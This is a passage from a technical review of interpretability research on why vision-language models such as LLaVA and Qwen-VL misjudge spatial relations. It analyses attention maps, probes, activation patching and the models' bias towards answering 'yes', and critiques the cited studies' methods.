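The spatial relation shown in each photograph may account for part of this result. LLaVA was more accurate on "left" and "right" than on "on" and "under", and it never got all four photographs in a set correct. A bottle under an armchair and a bottle beside it take up different areas of the picture. If overlap tends to be higher when objects are side by side, it will predict correctness even if attention has nothing to do with the errors. Calculating the AUROC separately for each relation would test this.

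Giving the whole image more attention didn't help. It lowered accuracy on the furniture photographs from 60.3% to as little as 56.7%. Chen and colleagues therefore changed how the attention was distributed among the patches. Before the softmax turns them into weights, each patch has a raw attention score $A_j$. Their first method, ScalingVis, multiplies the scores of all image patches by a number $\alpha$, which gives

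$$\frac{a_i'}{a_j'} = \left(\frac{a_i}{a_j}\right)^{\alpha}$$

for any two patches. If one patch has four times the weight of another, an $\alpha$ of 2 raises the ratio to 16, and an $\alpha$ of 0.5 reduces it to 2. Values above 1 sharpen the map and values below 1 smooth it. The change applies to the final input token in every layer and head.

Their second method, AdaptVis, smooths the attention when the model's confidence in its original answer is low and sharpens it when that confidence is high. The researchers tuned the settings on a small validation set for each dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent.

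| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | With AdaptVis | LLaVA-1.6 | With AdaptVis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp, furniture | 60.3 | 84.9 | 48.2 | 98.2 |
| What'sUp, tabletop | 73.1 | 83.8 | 63.0 | 73.4 |
| COCO, two objects | 58.2 | 59.9 | 41.8 | 47.7 |
| Visual Genome, two objects | 40.8 | 48.1 | 7.3 | 17.2 |
| VSR, yes/no | 62.4 | 65.0 | 58.8 | 62.7 |

(LLaVA-1.5-7B scored near chance on What'sUp in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, so the baseline probably depends on the prompt or the scoring.)

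Changing attention can change the model's answers, and on staged photographs it can greatly improve them, but this doesn't establish that misplaced attention caused the original errors. Smoothing usually worked better than sharpening on the staged photographs, so the model didn't simply need to focus harder on what it was already attending to. Because $\alpha$ applies only to image patches, it also changes the balance between image and text.

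VSR is the closest of these tests to the experiment on coloured shapes, because its answers are "yes" or "no". LLaVA-1.5's accuracy there rose by only 2.6 points, but its $F_1$ score rose from 51.3% to 62.5%. If $F_1$ refers to the "yes" answers and half of the statements are true, these figures imply the following rates:

| LLaVA-1.5 on VSR | Hit rate | False-positive rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
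| Original | 40% | 15% | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| With AdaptVis | 58% | 28% | 0.78 | 0.18 |

On this reading, the adjustment lowered the threshold for answering "yes" without changing sensitivity. Before the adjustment, LLaVA-1.5 leaned towards "no", although it had leaned towards "yes" on coloured shapes.

### Depth-guided attention in Qwen3-VL

Some questions require attention to objects they don't name. In some of the hidden-object problems by Maheshwari and colleagues, for example, the relevant patches show partly hidden objects behind the named one.

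The researchers analysed 163 failures of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on such problems. Using estimated depth, they divided each picture into the named object, the nearby patches at the depth where the answer should be, and everything else. If $A_T$, $A_D$ and $A_I$ are the amounts of attention on these three regions, their measure, depth-guided attention relevance, is

$$\text{DGAR} = \frac{A_D}{A_T + A_D + A_I}$$

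The region containing the answer got less than 5% of the attention, and everything else got about 80%. The researchers labelled each failure by the region with the most attention, which put all 163 failures in the category "attention dispersed".

The label is less informative than it sounds. Maheshwari and colleagues compare the 5% with a chance level of one third, but a region that covers 4% of the patches would get only 4% of the attention if it were spread evenly. "Everything else" is usually the largest region and contains most of the sinks. Since sinks can hold 66% of the attention on the image in a layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, they could produce the label almost by themselves. The counts also cover only failures, so they can't show whether attention is less dispersed when the model is right.

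The researchers then used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another, to look for the point where the model loses spatial information. They replaced either the named object or the region with the answer with noise, then restored the clean state at one point in the model at a time. The recovery score compares the probability $p$ of the model's original answer in the three runs:

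$$S = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

A score of 1 means that restoring the state fully undoes the damage. Scores were close to 1 throughout the image encoder and at the first layer of the language model. They fell to between 0.15 and 0.30 at the visual-token merger, which sits between the two and compresses each two-by-two block of patches into one token. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that spatial information becomes inaccessible at the merger.

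That conclusion is doubtful. The original answer was wrong in all 163 cases, so the score measures how well restoration brings back a wrong answer, not whether correct spatial information survives. The clean state in the language model's first layer also comes from the merger, so if restoring that state brings the answer back, the information behind the answer must have passed through the merger. Qwen3-VL has a main merger and three additional ones, so restoring one may still let damaged input through the others.

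The noise test is more useful. Noise on the object named in the question affected the model's wrong answers more often than noise on the region with the correct answer, so the model was relying more on the named object than on the objects behind it.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in their questions and in what they measure about attention.

| Study | Questions | Measure | Link to correctness |
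|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Relations in staged photographs | Overlap with both objects | Strong at layer 17 |
| Mann and colleagues | Mostly objects, counting and relations | Clusters and entropy | None in the pooled data |
| Liu and colleagues | Text in images | Attention on marked evidence | High for right and wrong answers |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | Hidden objects | Attention on the region with the answer | Low in failures, no figures for successes |

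The first two results are compatible because overlap measures where attention falls, while clusters and entropy measure its shape. Chen and colleagues' results may differ from Liu and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A model can find the right line on a receipt but misread it, or fail to find one of the objects in a relation question. Both kinds of failure can occur in relation questions. Ma and colleagues found nearly identical attention maps for right and wrong answers about direction, so those errors probably arose after the model had located the objects.

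Attention also varies by layer. *SAGE* (2026) reports that attention in the early and final layers collapses onto the same patches whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with the prompt. The strongest results for LLaVA-1.5 also came from middle layers, 11 to 15 on coloured shapes and 17 on photographs. Mann and colleagues saw the entropy of LLaVA's attention drop sharply at layer 2 and then barely change until the end, which they interpret as the model fixing on visual features early. But *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* found that sink tokens start to act as sinks after layer 2, so the drop may partly reflect sinks forming.

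Averaging over heads can hide the relevant signal. *Attention in Space* (2026) found that only a few heads specialise in spatial tasks, and that disabling them lowers performance. If two of a layer's 32 heads track the objects, the other 30 will dominate the average.

The choice of token can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues and Maheshwari and colleagues measured attention from the end of the input, but Cui and colleagues cite patching evidence that Qwen3-VL-4B gets spatial relations through the words of the question and not directly from the image. The final token could then receive the relation while paying little attention to either object. Background patches also contain some information about the layout, but any measure based on object outlines treats those patches as irrelevant.

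Even where misplaced attention causes errors, it explains only part of LLaVA's behaviour on coloured shapes. Failing to locate the circle or the star would lower sensitivity, but it wouldn't explain why the model answers "yes" when uncertain.

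## Whether the model represents the relation and uses it

Researchers have to examine LLaVA's hidden states, not just its attention maps, to find out whether it represents the circle as below the star when it wrongly answers "yes". They can read those states to see what information they contain, or change them to see whether the answer depends on that information.

### The logit lens

LLaVA normally turns only the hidden state from its last layer into scores for words. The logit lens does the same with the state from an earlier layer. One takes the final token's hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ after layer $\ell$, applies the normalisation that usually follows layer 32, and multiplies the result by the model's output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each word in the vocabulary:

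$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U \,\text{Norm}\big(h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" at a given layer shows which answer the model would favour if it stopped there. Computing this difference at every layer shows how the answer develops.

Karthikeyan and colleagues applied the logit lens to their yes/no relation questions. At all five levels of complexity, "yes" was more probable than "no" in most layers. The probability of "yes" rose sharply in the middle layers, while that of "no" stayed low through most of the network. So the lean towards "yes" arises before the last few layers.

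Readings from early layers can mislead, because the output matrix was trained to read states from layer 32, and earlier layers may store the same information in a different form. It is also unclear where the lean toward "yes" comes from. The prompt offers "yes" and "no" as the only answers, which might be enough to raise "yes" in the middle layers whatever the picture contains. Blank pictures would be a useful comparison, since LLaVA mostly answers "no" to those. If "yes" still rose in the middle layers, the shapes couldn't be the cause. Karthikeyan and colleagues don't report this comparison.

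### The linear probe

A linear probe can find any fact that a weighted sum of the model's activations can pick out, whereas the logit lens can only find information that already favours one word over another.

Karthikeyan and colleagues ran the level 2 questions through LLaVA, saved the final token's hidden state at each layer, and labelled each state with the correct answer. For every layer they then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each of the state's 4,096 numbers a weight and calculates

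$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Fitting means choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the result matches the correct answers as closely as possible. LLaVA itself doesn't change. To test the probe on new questions, the researchers split the data into five parts, called folds, fitted the probe on four of them and tested it on the fifth. They did this five times, testing on a different fold each time.

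The probe's accuracy jumped to 80.4% at layer 16 and then levelled off. LLaVA itself answered 54.0% of these questions correctly. Karthikeyan and colleagues conclude that LLaVA represents the visual information but fails when converting it into a "yes" or "no".

### How much the 80.4% can support

Much of this gap comes from the threshold. The probe learns its threshold through $b$, while LLaVA's is extremely lenient. LLaVA's answers at level 2 imply a sensitivity that would get about 70% right with a neutral threshold. It also got 75.0% when it chose between two directions, without any probe. This level has roughly 300 yes/no questions and half as many direction questions, so the difference between 75.0% and 80.4% could easily be chance.

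The probe's score may also be too high. It has 4,096 weights and is trained on only about 240 questions, so it can fit almost any set of answers, and the test is meaningful only if the test questions are new. Karthikeyan and colleagues drew each scene on both a black and a white background, but they don't mention keeping the two versions in the same fold. If the two were split, a probe could learn from the black version that the answer to "Is the pink circle above the green star?" is "yes", and then be tested on the same question about the white version.

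With random folds, a question's twin would be in the training data about four times out of five. A probe that recognised every such twin and guessed the rest would score around 90% without any information about positions. A real probe wouldn't memorise this well, and similar questions about the same scene with opposite answers would cause it to make errors. But such a leak could still account for much of the 80.4%.

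The jump at layer 16 doesn't rule this out. In LLaVA models, information from the question's words reaches the final token fairly late, so layer 16 might be where the final token first holds enough of the question for a probe to recognise it. Keeping all questions about a scene in the same fold would show whether this is the explanation.

Even without a leak, a successful probe doesn't show that LLaVA uses the information the probe finds, as Karthikeyan and colleagues acknowledge. Later layers may not use it. Or the probe may be detecting the same weak preference that already shows in LLaVA's scores for "yes" and "no". In that case LLaVA does use the information, but its effect is too weak to overcome the bias towards "yes".

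### A relation that the model uses but outweighs

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, avoided the leak and compared the probe with a better threshold. Zhou built 355 pairs of construction scenes that differed only in whether a worker stood near an excavator or far from it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B had to answer "hazard" or "safe".

Probes distinguished near from far scenes with an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL when both scenes of a pair were in the same fold. The answers also reflected this information to some extent, since the score for "hazard" was higher for the near scene in 79% of pairs for Qwen and 73% for InternVL. Yet Qwen classified 74% of the far scenes as hazardous, and InternVL classified all of them that way.

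Zhou describes the score for "hazard" relative to "safe" as

$$S = b + \Delta r + \varepsilon$$

where $r$ is 1 for a near worker and 0 for a far one, $\Delta$ is the average effect of moving the worker closer, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. If $b$ is well above zero, the model raises false alarms even when it registers the distance correctly.

A third version of each scene, with no worker, shows how much of $b$ comes from the worker's presence. The correct answer is "safe" both without a worker and with a distant one, so adding a distant worker shouldn't matter. But the worker's presence affected the score 2.4 times as much as the worker's distance in Qwen and 3.2 times as much in InternVL. When Zhou removed the worker, Qwen's rate of "hazard" answers fell to 11%.

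This is close to existence bias, and it occurs in two models much newer than LLaVA-1.5. The presence of both objects counts as evidence for a relation, even though the model also has information about the relation itself. However, "hazard" is a judgement about risk, and a worker anywhere on the site does make an accident more likely, whereas the presence of a circle doesn't make it more likely to be above a star.

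Using the relation that Zhou had read from the hidden states helped more than changing the threshold. With Qwen, this raised the share of safe scenes correctly identified from 36% to 58% without missing more hazards. The hidden states therefore held usable information that the answers didn't fully reflect.

Dan found a similar gap in openly available models on *CueClash*. Excluding statements about which object was closer, a probe at the answer position correctly classified 65.8% of the statements with misleading cues as true or false, while the models' answers were correct for 51.0%.

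Other studies find that the model represents the relation poorly. *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (2026) reports that probes recovered only weak information about position, which was similar whether the model succeeded or failed. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) disabled part of the model's processing at selected tokens in a test on VSR. Disabling it at the objects' tokens affected correct and incorrect answers differently in four of seven categories of relation, while disabling it at the answer position produced no such difference in any category. These errors therefore seem to arise mostly when the model represents the objects, before it forms an answer.

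### Locating objects and relating them

In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu and colleagues examined whether a model needs to know exactly where two objects are before it can say how they relate. They used 614 photographs from What'sUp, keeping only left and right for the furniture scenes and adding front and behind for the tabletop scenes. The models had two tasks:

- **Localisation:** give the coordinates of a box around each object. The score is the average success rate under three standards of overlap with the true box.
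- **Relation:** choose the correct relation from four options.

LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 40.2% on relations, between the 7B version, which was at chance, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was almost always right.

The researchers then replaced one object's visual tokens with an average token calculated from thousands of other photographs. They did this after the image encoder ran and before the language model started. The table shows Qwen's results when they replaced the subject's tokens.

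| Tokens replaced | Share of the image | Subject localised | Relation correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.5% | 96.1% |
| Subject without its edge | 2.2% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Whole subject | 4.2% | 19.6% | 94.8% |
| Subject and a one-token border | 6.7% | 2.6% | 89.7% |
| Random tokens | 6.7% | 83.3% | 94.5% |

Without the subject's tokens, Qwen could rarely draw a correct box around the subject but still almost always identified which side it was on. Relation accuracy fell noticeably only when the surrounding tokens were removed too. Liu and colleagues conclude that relations depend on a rough layout and don't require exact boundaries.

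Information about the layout could remain after the replacement in several ways. The encoder lets patches exchange information, so the tokens next to a mug may already contain information about the mug. A patch of average tokens also marks where the object was, much as a black box does. The researchers also replaced only one object at a time. If the plate is on the right side of the photograph, the mug is probably on the left, so the model can answer without any information from the mug itself.

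Liu and colleagues also blocked the text tokens from using information in the objects' visual tokens. Blocking this in all layers reduced LLaVA-1.5-13B's localisation to almost zero and its relation accuracy to close to chance. Qwen also got much worse at both tasks, and its performance fell further than when the researchers blocked random tokens. The models' answers about relations therefore depend on information from the objects' tokens.

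This need not conflict with the replacement test, because the two interventions differ. A replaced token is still part of the sequence, so in the language model it can collect information from earlier visual tokens and pass it on, which blocking attention prevents.

Blocking only four layers at a time had more specific effects. Qwen's localisation suffered most from blocks within layers 16 to 23, while its relation accuracy depended on several groups of early and middle layers. LLaVA-1.5-13B's localisation suffered most when layers 16 to 19 were blocked, and most of the four-layer blocks had little effect on its relation accuracy.

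### When the relation appears

To see at which layers position information becomes available, Liu and colleagues trained probes to recover the row and column of each visual token. Probe accuracy peaked around layer 14 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 in the 13B model and layer 10 in Qwen. With the logit lens, Qwen's accuracy on the relation questions stayed near chance in the early layers and improved sharply only after layer 19, reaching about 97% at the end. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy stayed near chance in every layer.

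Position therefore comes before relation in Qwen, but in LLaVA-1.5-7B it doesn't lead to a correct relation. The probes recover where a patch is, but not which object it belongs to or where that object is relative to another, so a model could pass this test without comparing the objects' positions.

Liu and colleagues next looked for the attention heads that carry out each task. They paired each photograph with an edited version with one object removed, then copied the output of a single head from the original run into the run on the edited version. Removing the object lowers the model's support for the correct answer, and a head's score is the fraction of that drop that copying its output reverses.

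Most heads scored near zero. The ten highest-scoring heads for localisation and the ten for relations had three heads in common in LLaVA-1.5-13B and two in each of the other models. Disabling the relation heads reduced relation accuracy most, but disabling the localisation heads also reduced it considerably. The tasks thus seem to use partly separate heads that build on some of the same information.

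Disabling specialised heads can have a large effect. In *Attention in Space*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 53.4% on questions about spatial perception when the heads linked to that skill were disabled, compared with 75.9% when the same number of random heads were disabled.

Some of the relation heads that Liu and colleagues found may only carry information about whether an object is present. For this test they used yes/no questions, and kept only cases in which the model was right about the original photograph and did worse when the object was removed. Removing an object tends to push the answer towards "no", so the correct answer in most of these cases was probably "yes". A head that only carried information about the object's presence could then restore the "yes". This is a particular concern for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which had high-scoring relation heads despite performing at chance on the four-way relation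 questions.

### Activation patching with three coloured squares

Copying a head's output from one run into another is a form of activation patching. The remaining layers then run as usual. If the two runs had different answers and the copy changes the second run's answer to the first's, the answer depends on the copied output, which a probe alone can't show.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) presents a case in which the new answer also shows what kind of information the state contains. Suppose a picture shows a red, a green and a blue square from left to right, and the model has to complete "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". The answer is "red". The other run uses a picture with different colours and a question about the square on the right, and its answer is "black".

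The researchers copied the final token's hidden state from the "black" run into the "red" run, one layer at a time. There are three informative outcomes:

- **Red:** the copied state doesn't yet affect the answer.
- **Blue:** the state contains the position "third square", and later layers look up the colour of the third square in the original picture.
- **Black:** the state contains the colour itself.

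Patching layers 0 to 19 of Qwen2-VL-7B produced the answer red, patching layers 20 to 22 produced blue, and patching layers 23 to 27 produced black. The model therefore identifies the square the question is about before it retrieves the square's colour. The four other models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families, went through the same sequence at different depths.

A model that only checked which objects were present couldn't produce this pattern. Blue was neither the answer in the original run nor part of the copied information, so the model must have combined a position from one run with a colour from the other. Four of the five models also answered at least 96% of these questions correctly. Some VLMs clearly compute relations, so existence bias can't be a general property of VLMs.

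A lean towards "yes" could still affect the models' yes/no answers, but this test could not detect it because the models answered with a colour. Zhou's results suggest that a model can register a relation and still give more weight to the presence of objects.

### Layout information in the background

Cui and colleagues then looked for the origin of the position information. They trained a probe on the squares' visual tokens, taken directly after the image encoder, to predict whether a square was first, second or third. The probe was almost perfect on new pictures. When they applied it to the empty background, it gave the same answer throughout a vertical strip, labelling tokens above and below the left square "first" and those above and below the right square "third".

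Patching showed that the model relies on these strips. The researchers swapped the position information of the left and right squares by copying tokens from another picture, while keeping the colours the same. Swapping only the two-by-two block of tokens that covered each square didn't reliably change the answer. Swapping the strips, which were four tokens wide and included the background, made the model name the square on the opposite side.

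The language model can partly make up for missing layout information. Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with tokens from a picture of the same square alone in the centre, and replaced the background tokens with tokens from an empty picture. This kept the colours but removed the encoder's layout information. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy dropped from 100% to 60%, still above chance (33%). Further patching suggested that the language model was rebuilding the squares' order in layers 11 to 20.

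Pixtral-12B was an exception, as it seemed to build the order mainly in its language model. It also answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly.

These results affect how to interpret tests that hide objects. Deleting an object's visual tokens after the encoder doesn't necessarily delete its position, because the background tokens may still contain it. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the model ignores where the object is. Removing the object from the picture before encoding avoids this problem. Karthikeyan and colleagues did that with their coloured shapes, so leftover background information can't explain why LLaVA kept answering "yes". Painting a black box over an object in a photograph only partly avoids the problem, since the encoder never receives the object but does receive a box in the same place.

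### Strengthening the layout signal

Cui and colleagues tested the account on ordinary photographs, using questions from COCO-spatial, a set of COCO photographs with labelled relations. The models chose between "left" and "right" or "above" and "below". The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it with the options in both orders.

The researchers multiplied the directions their probes had learned by a strength $\alpha$ between 1 and 15, added them to every visual token, and counted how many of the original errors disappeared. The best-known result, that this corrects up to 55% of errors, comes from choosing the best strength separately for each question. That requires knowing the correct answer, so the 55% figure is an upper limit.

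| How they chose the strength | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each question | 54.5% | 40.2% |
| One value for all questions | 42.6% | 26.8% |
| On other questions, left/right | 32.3% | 22.0% |
| On other questions, above/below | 38.1% | 28.6% |
| Random direction, separately for each question | 13.1% | 9.6% |

The two rows with a strength chosen on other questions give the fairest estimates, although each is based on only 21 to 41 errors. On left/right questions, the probe's directions corrected hardly more of Gemma's errors than random directions, which corrected 17.1%.

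The intervention can also make correct answers wrong. At a fixed strength of 6 on the full set, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 60.0% to 70.9%, but Gemma's only from 52.7% to 53.6%. Gemma gained little because the intervention corrected 22.6% of its errors but made 18.5% of its correct answers wrong. A weak layout signal therefore probably causes a fair share of Qwen's errors, but the evidence for this is weaker in Gemma.

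### Shuffled tokens and oversized vectors

In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose that LLaVA-1.5 has trouble with relations because its visual tokens mask information about their order. When they randomly shuffled the 576 visual tokens before passing them to the language model, accuracy on four benchmarks fell by only 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points. On the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench, it fell from 56.6% to 56.3%.

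Shuffling the image tokens changes only their order in the sequence. The encoder has already added position information to each token, and that information moves with the token. The language model could use this information and ignore the tokens' order, so the shuffling result doesn't establish that the model treats a picture as an unordered set of patches.

The benchmarks may also require little information about position. When Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA with all 576 image tokens averaged into one, accuracy fell by at most 8.5 points on each of three benchmarks.

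Their explanation concerns the vectors' lengths, called norms. Visual tokens had norms between about 10 and 1,000, while text tokens had norms of around 1 or less. An attention score depends on the product of two vectors' lengths and on the angle between them, and sequence order affects only the angle. Qi and colleagues argue that the model learns to scale down the very large scores from visual tokens, which also weakens the effect of the tokens' order.

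This argument has a gap. LLaVA's language model rescales every token's vector to a standard size before each attention step, so a long vector can't directly inflate the attention scores. Its length could still matter because each layer adds its update to the existing vector, and the same update changes a long vector proportionally less than a short one.

Retraining is a more practical test. Qi and colleagues trained one version of LLaVA with visual tokens scaled to the size of text tokens, and another that also received features from the encoder's middle layers, which preserve more local detail. They tested both on 3,000 questions about simple coloured shapes.

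| Questions | LLaVA-1.5 | Rescaled tokens | Rescaled, with middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56.6% | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Relations, objects named by colour | 37.0% | 42.4% | 47.2% |
| Relations, objects named by shape | 34.4% | 32.8% | 40.8% |
| Relations, objects named by both | 39.4% | 41.8% | 50.6% |

Rescaling alone helped a little, but it made answers to questions about shapes slightly worse. Adding the middle layers helped more, so the spatial detail the encoder passes on seems to matter at least as much as the size of the vectors.

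### Spatial IDs

*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the step where LLaVA connects positions in the picture to the words in the question. The researchers asked the model the same left/right question about a photograph and its mirror image, then copied part of the hidden states from the mirrored run into the original one.

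Copying the visual tokens in early layers reversed the answer, but copying them in later layers had no effect. Copying all the text tokens reversed the answer only in later layers. Copying just the words for the objects, such as "dog", changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. This suggests the model attaches each object's position to the word that names it, then computes the relation from the words.

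To isolate this position information, the researchers pasted objects into each cell of a four-by-four grid and recorded the hidden state $\phi$ of the object's name. For each object $o$, they subtracted its average state over all 16 cells, which removes most of what is specific to a dog or a bottle. Averaging the remainder over $N$ objects gives the "spatial ID" of the cell in row $i$ and column $j$:

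$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\left[\phi(o;i,j) - \bar{\phi}(o)\right]$$

If models use these IDs, changing an object's ID should change what the model answers about it. Kang and colleagues tested 11 models on COCO-spatial by replacing the ID in an object's name with one from the opposite side. This reversed the model's preference in a median of about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random changes of the same size. Replacing the ID clearly had the larger effect, but random changes reversed the preference often enough to show that a change this large also disturbs the model in other ways.

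Information can also be present well before it affects the answer. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, applied similar changes to ten models that were asked which quarter of a picture contained an object. Changing the object's name in the first few layers hardly affected the answers, even though the position was already readable there. Changes in the middle layers moved up to about a third of the answers to the intended quarter, beyond what random changes achieved. These results concern location more than relations, because a question about one object's position doesn't require comparing it with another object.

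The spatial-ID account and the background-strip results fit together fairly well as different stages of the same process, in which the encoder spreads layout information over the visual tokens and the language model then attaches it to the objects' names. But the timing differs. In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping the strips changed the answer up to layer 24 of 28, while Kang and colleagues found that visual tokens stopped mattering after the middle layers. The questions also differed. Retrieving a square's colour may require the model to use the image again, while choosing "left" or "right" may not.

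### Where LLaVA's errors begin

Kang and colleagues also used spatial IDs to examine LLaVA-1.5-7B's mistakes. They used the hidden states of both objects' names to infer where the model had placed each object, then compared this with the true arrangement. When LLaVA confused left and right, the IDs tended to be wrong in the same way. In those cases, the model seems to have represented the positions wrongly and answered accordingly.

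Karthikeyan and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about the same model, that it has the right information but gives the wrong answer. The question format may explain the difference. Kang and colleagues had LLaVA choose between "left" and "right", so a bias towards "yes" couldn't add to its errors. Wrong information about position could explain many of LLaVA's errors when it chooses a direction, but not the additional errors it makes when it has to answer "yes" or "no".

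## Interventions on the "yes" answer

Researchers have also changed parts of the model, or retrained it, to find out what causes the wrong answers. A successful correction can show what an error depends on, but sometimes it works for a different reason than the researchers think.

### Hiding one side of the picture

Karthikeyan and colleagues blocked LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention to part of the picture while it answered yes/no relation questions. For a "right of" question, for example, they blocked the patches on the left. They did this in every layer and head of the language model, but the image encoder still processed the whole picture.

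The table gives percentages, and the number after each arrow is the result with the mask applied. The last column can be calculated from the other two because half of the statements are true.

| Level | Accuracy | False statements rejected | True statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.3 → 58.8 | 10.0 → 23.8 | 92.6 → 93.8 |
| 1 | 51.3 → 63.8 | 10.0 → 35.0 | 92.6 → 92.6 |
| 2 | 54.0 → 60.5 | 8.8 → 22.3 | 99.2 → 98.7 |
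| 3 | 51.9 → 53.2 | 3.9 → 7.0 | 99.9 → 99.4 |
| 4 | 50.6 → 52.6 | 1.2 → 5.5 | 100.0 → 99.7 |

Accuracy rose by 6.5 to 12.5 percentage points in scenes with two shapes, but by only 1.3 points with three shapes and 2.0 points with four. Nearly all of the gain came from rejecting more false statements.

The meaning of this gain depends on which part of the picture the mask hid, and the paper is inconsistent about that. Its text places the mask relative to the subject, so for "Is the circle above the star?" the mask would hide everything below the circle. But one figure shows that during false positives, attention fell below the star, where the circle is, without the mask and clustered around the star with it. This change makes more sense if the mask hid everything below the star.

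| Scene | Correct answer | Mask below the circle hides | Mask below the star hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle above star | yes | the star | neither |
| Star above circle | no | neither | the circle |

Either way, a named object tends to disappear in only one of the two cases, so the mask reveals the answer. A model that ignores the relation and only checks whether both named objects are visible would score 50% without a mask. It would score 100% with a mask below the star, because the circle is missing exactly when the statement is false, and 0% with a mask below the circle.

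The results fit a mask anchored on the star. LLaVA rejected more false statements and accepted about as many true ones as before. If the mask had hidden the star in every true case, LLaVA should have given fewer correct "yes" answers, since removing the reference object from the picture had a large effect at these levels.

If so, the mask is a weaker version of the object-removal test. With the mask, LLaVA still accepted 65% to 78% of the false statements at levels 0 to 2, but it kept only 41% to 57% of its "yes" answers when the subject was missing from the picture itself. The mask's smaller effect is unsurprising, because the encoder has already spread information about the circle to patches that the mask leaves visible.

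On this reading, the experiment modestly supports existence bias. The effect nearly vanished in fuller scenes, which favours the version of the hypothesis in which any objects count. If the mask was instead anchored on the subject, the result counts against existence bias, because hiding the star did not make LLaVA less likely to answer "yes". On either reading, the result could occur without LLaVA making better use of the relation. A useful control would hide an equally large region that contains neither named object.

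### Moving attention away from the opening instructions

*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* traces yes bias to the "system" tokens, which are all the tokens before the image, including the general instructions and the token that opens the sequence. In earlier studies, these tokens often received more than 70% of all attention. The researchers suspected that this left too little for the image and the "text", their term for the question.

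They tested this by setting the system tokens' attention to zero and dividing it between image and text in proportion to what each already had. If $\alpha_s$ is the system's share and $\alpha_r$ is the share of one of the two recipients, the new shares are

$$\alpha_s' = 0, \qquad \alpha_r' = \alpha_r + \alpha_s \cdot \frac{\alpha_r}{\alpha_{\text{image}} + \alpha_{\text{text}}}$$

Suppose the system has 0.7 of the attention, the image 0.1 and the text 0.2. The image gets a third of the 0.7 and ends up with 0.33. The text gets the rest and ends up with 0.67. Both shares grow by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

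The researchers made this change in the last eight of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers and tested the model on six benchmarks of paired yes/no questions. Among them, SugarCrepe pairs a correct caption with a slightly altered one, and Winoground pairs captions that contain the same words in a different order. The table shows percentages before and after the change. Sensitivity $d'$ and criterion $c$ are calculated from the published accuracy and yes rates, assuming equal variance.

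| Benchmark | "Yes" is correct | Yes rate | Accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 34.1 | 44.7 → 32.6 | 83.7 → 88.4 | 2.21 → 2.30 | −0.28 → 0.28 |
| HallusionBench | 42.2 | 89.8 → 59.6 | 45.6 → 53.3 | 0.22 → 0.26 | −1.30 → −0.27 |
| NaturalBench | 50.0 | 85.7 → 66.7 | 60.2 → 66.0 | 1.05 → 0.93 | −1.21 → −0.48 |
| SugarCrepe | 50.0 | 92.0 → 85.7 | 57.5 → 62.8 | 1.60 → 1.55 | −1.82 → −1.39 |
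| Winoground | 50.0 | 95.4 → 75.4 | 53.4 → 57.9 | 0.84 → 0.51 | −1.83 → −0.71 |
| MME | 50.0 | 42.3 → 29.0 | 79.0 → 72.8 | 1.67 → 1.59 | 0.28 → 0.75 |

LLaVA originally answered "yes" about 90% of the time or more on three of the six benchmarks. Moving the attention lowered the yes rate on all six and raised accuracy on five, but accuracy on MME fell by six points.

The last two columns suggest that this happened because the threshold for "yes" became stricter in every case, while the model hardly got better at telling true from false. On Winoground, it may have got worse. A stricter threshold helps a model that says "yes" too often, but LLaVA already said "yes" too rarely on MME, so the same shift hurt its performance there.

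The researchers propose instead that attention to the system tokens makes the model rely on a coarse summary of its input, and that the model defaults to "yes" when the summary isn't enough. Many MME questions are about what kind of place or artwork a picture shows, and a coarse summary may be enough to answer them. The other five benchmarks depend on small details.

They support this with the object questions from POPE. In its adversarial part, the absent objects are ones that would fit the scene, so a coarse impression is misleading. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.1% in that part but fell from 90.4% to 88.7% in the part with randomly chosen objects. The threshold can explain this too. In both parts, "yes" was the correct answer to half of the questions. LLaVA answered "yes" to 57.9% of the adversarial questions and 49.7% of the random ones, so only the adversarial part had an excess of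 "yes" answers to correct.

Their other evidence is that the average similarity between image and text hidden states in the last eight layers fell on every benchmark, for example from 0.139 to 0.100 on BEAF (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). The researchers interpret this as less blending of image and text. But image and text tokens both draw on the same system tokens, so removing that shared input could make their states less alike even if neither became more detailed.

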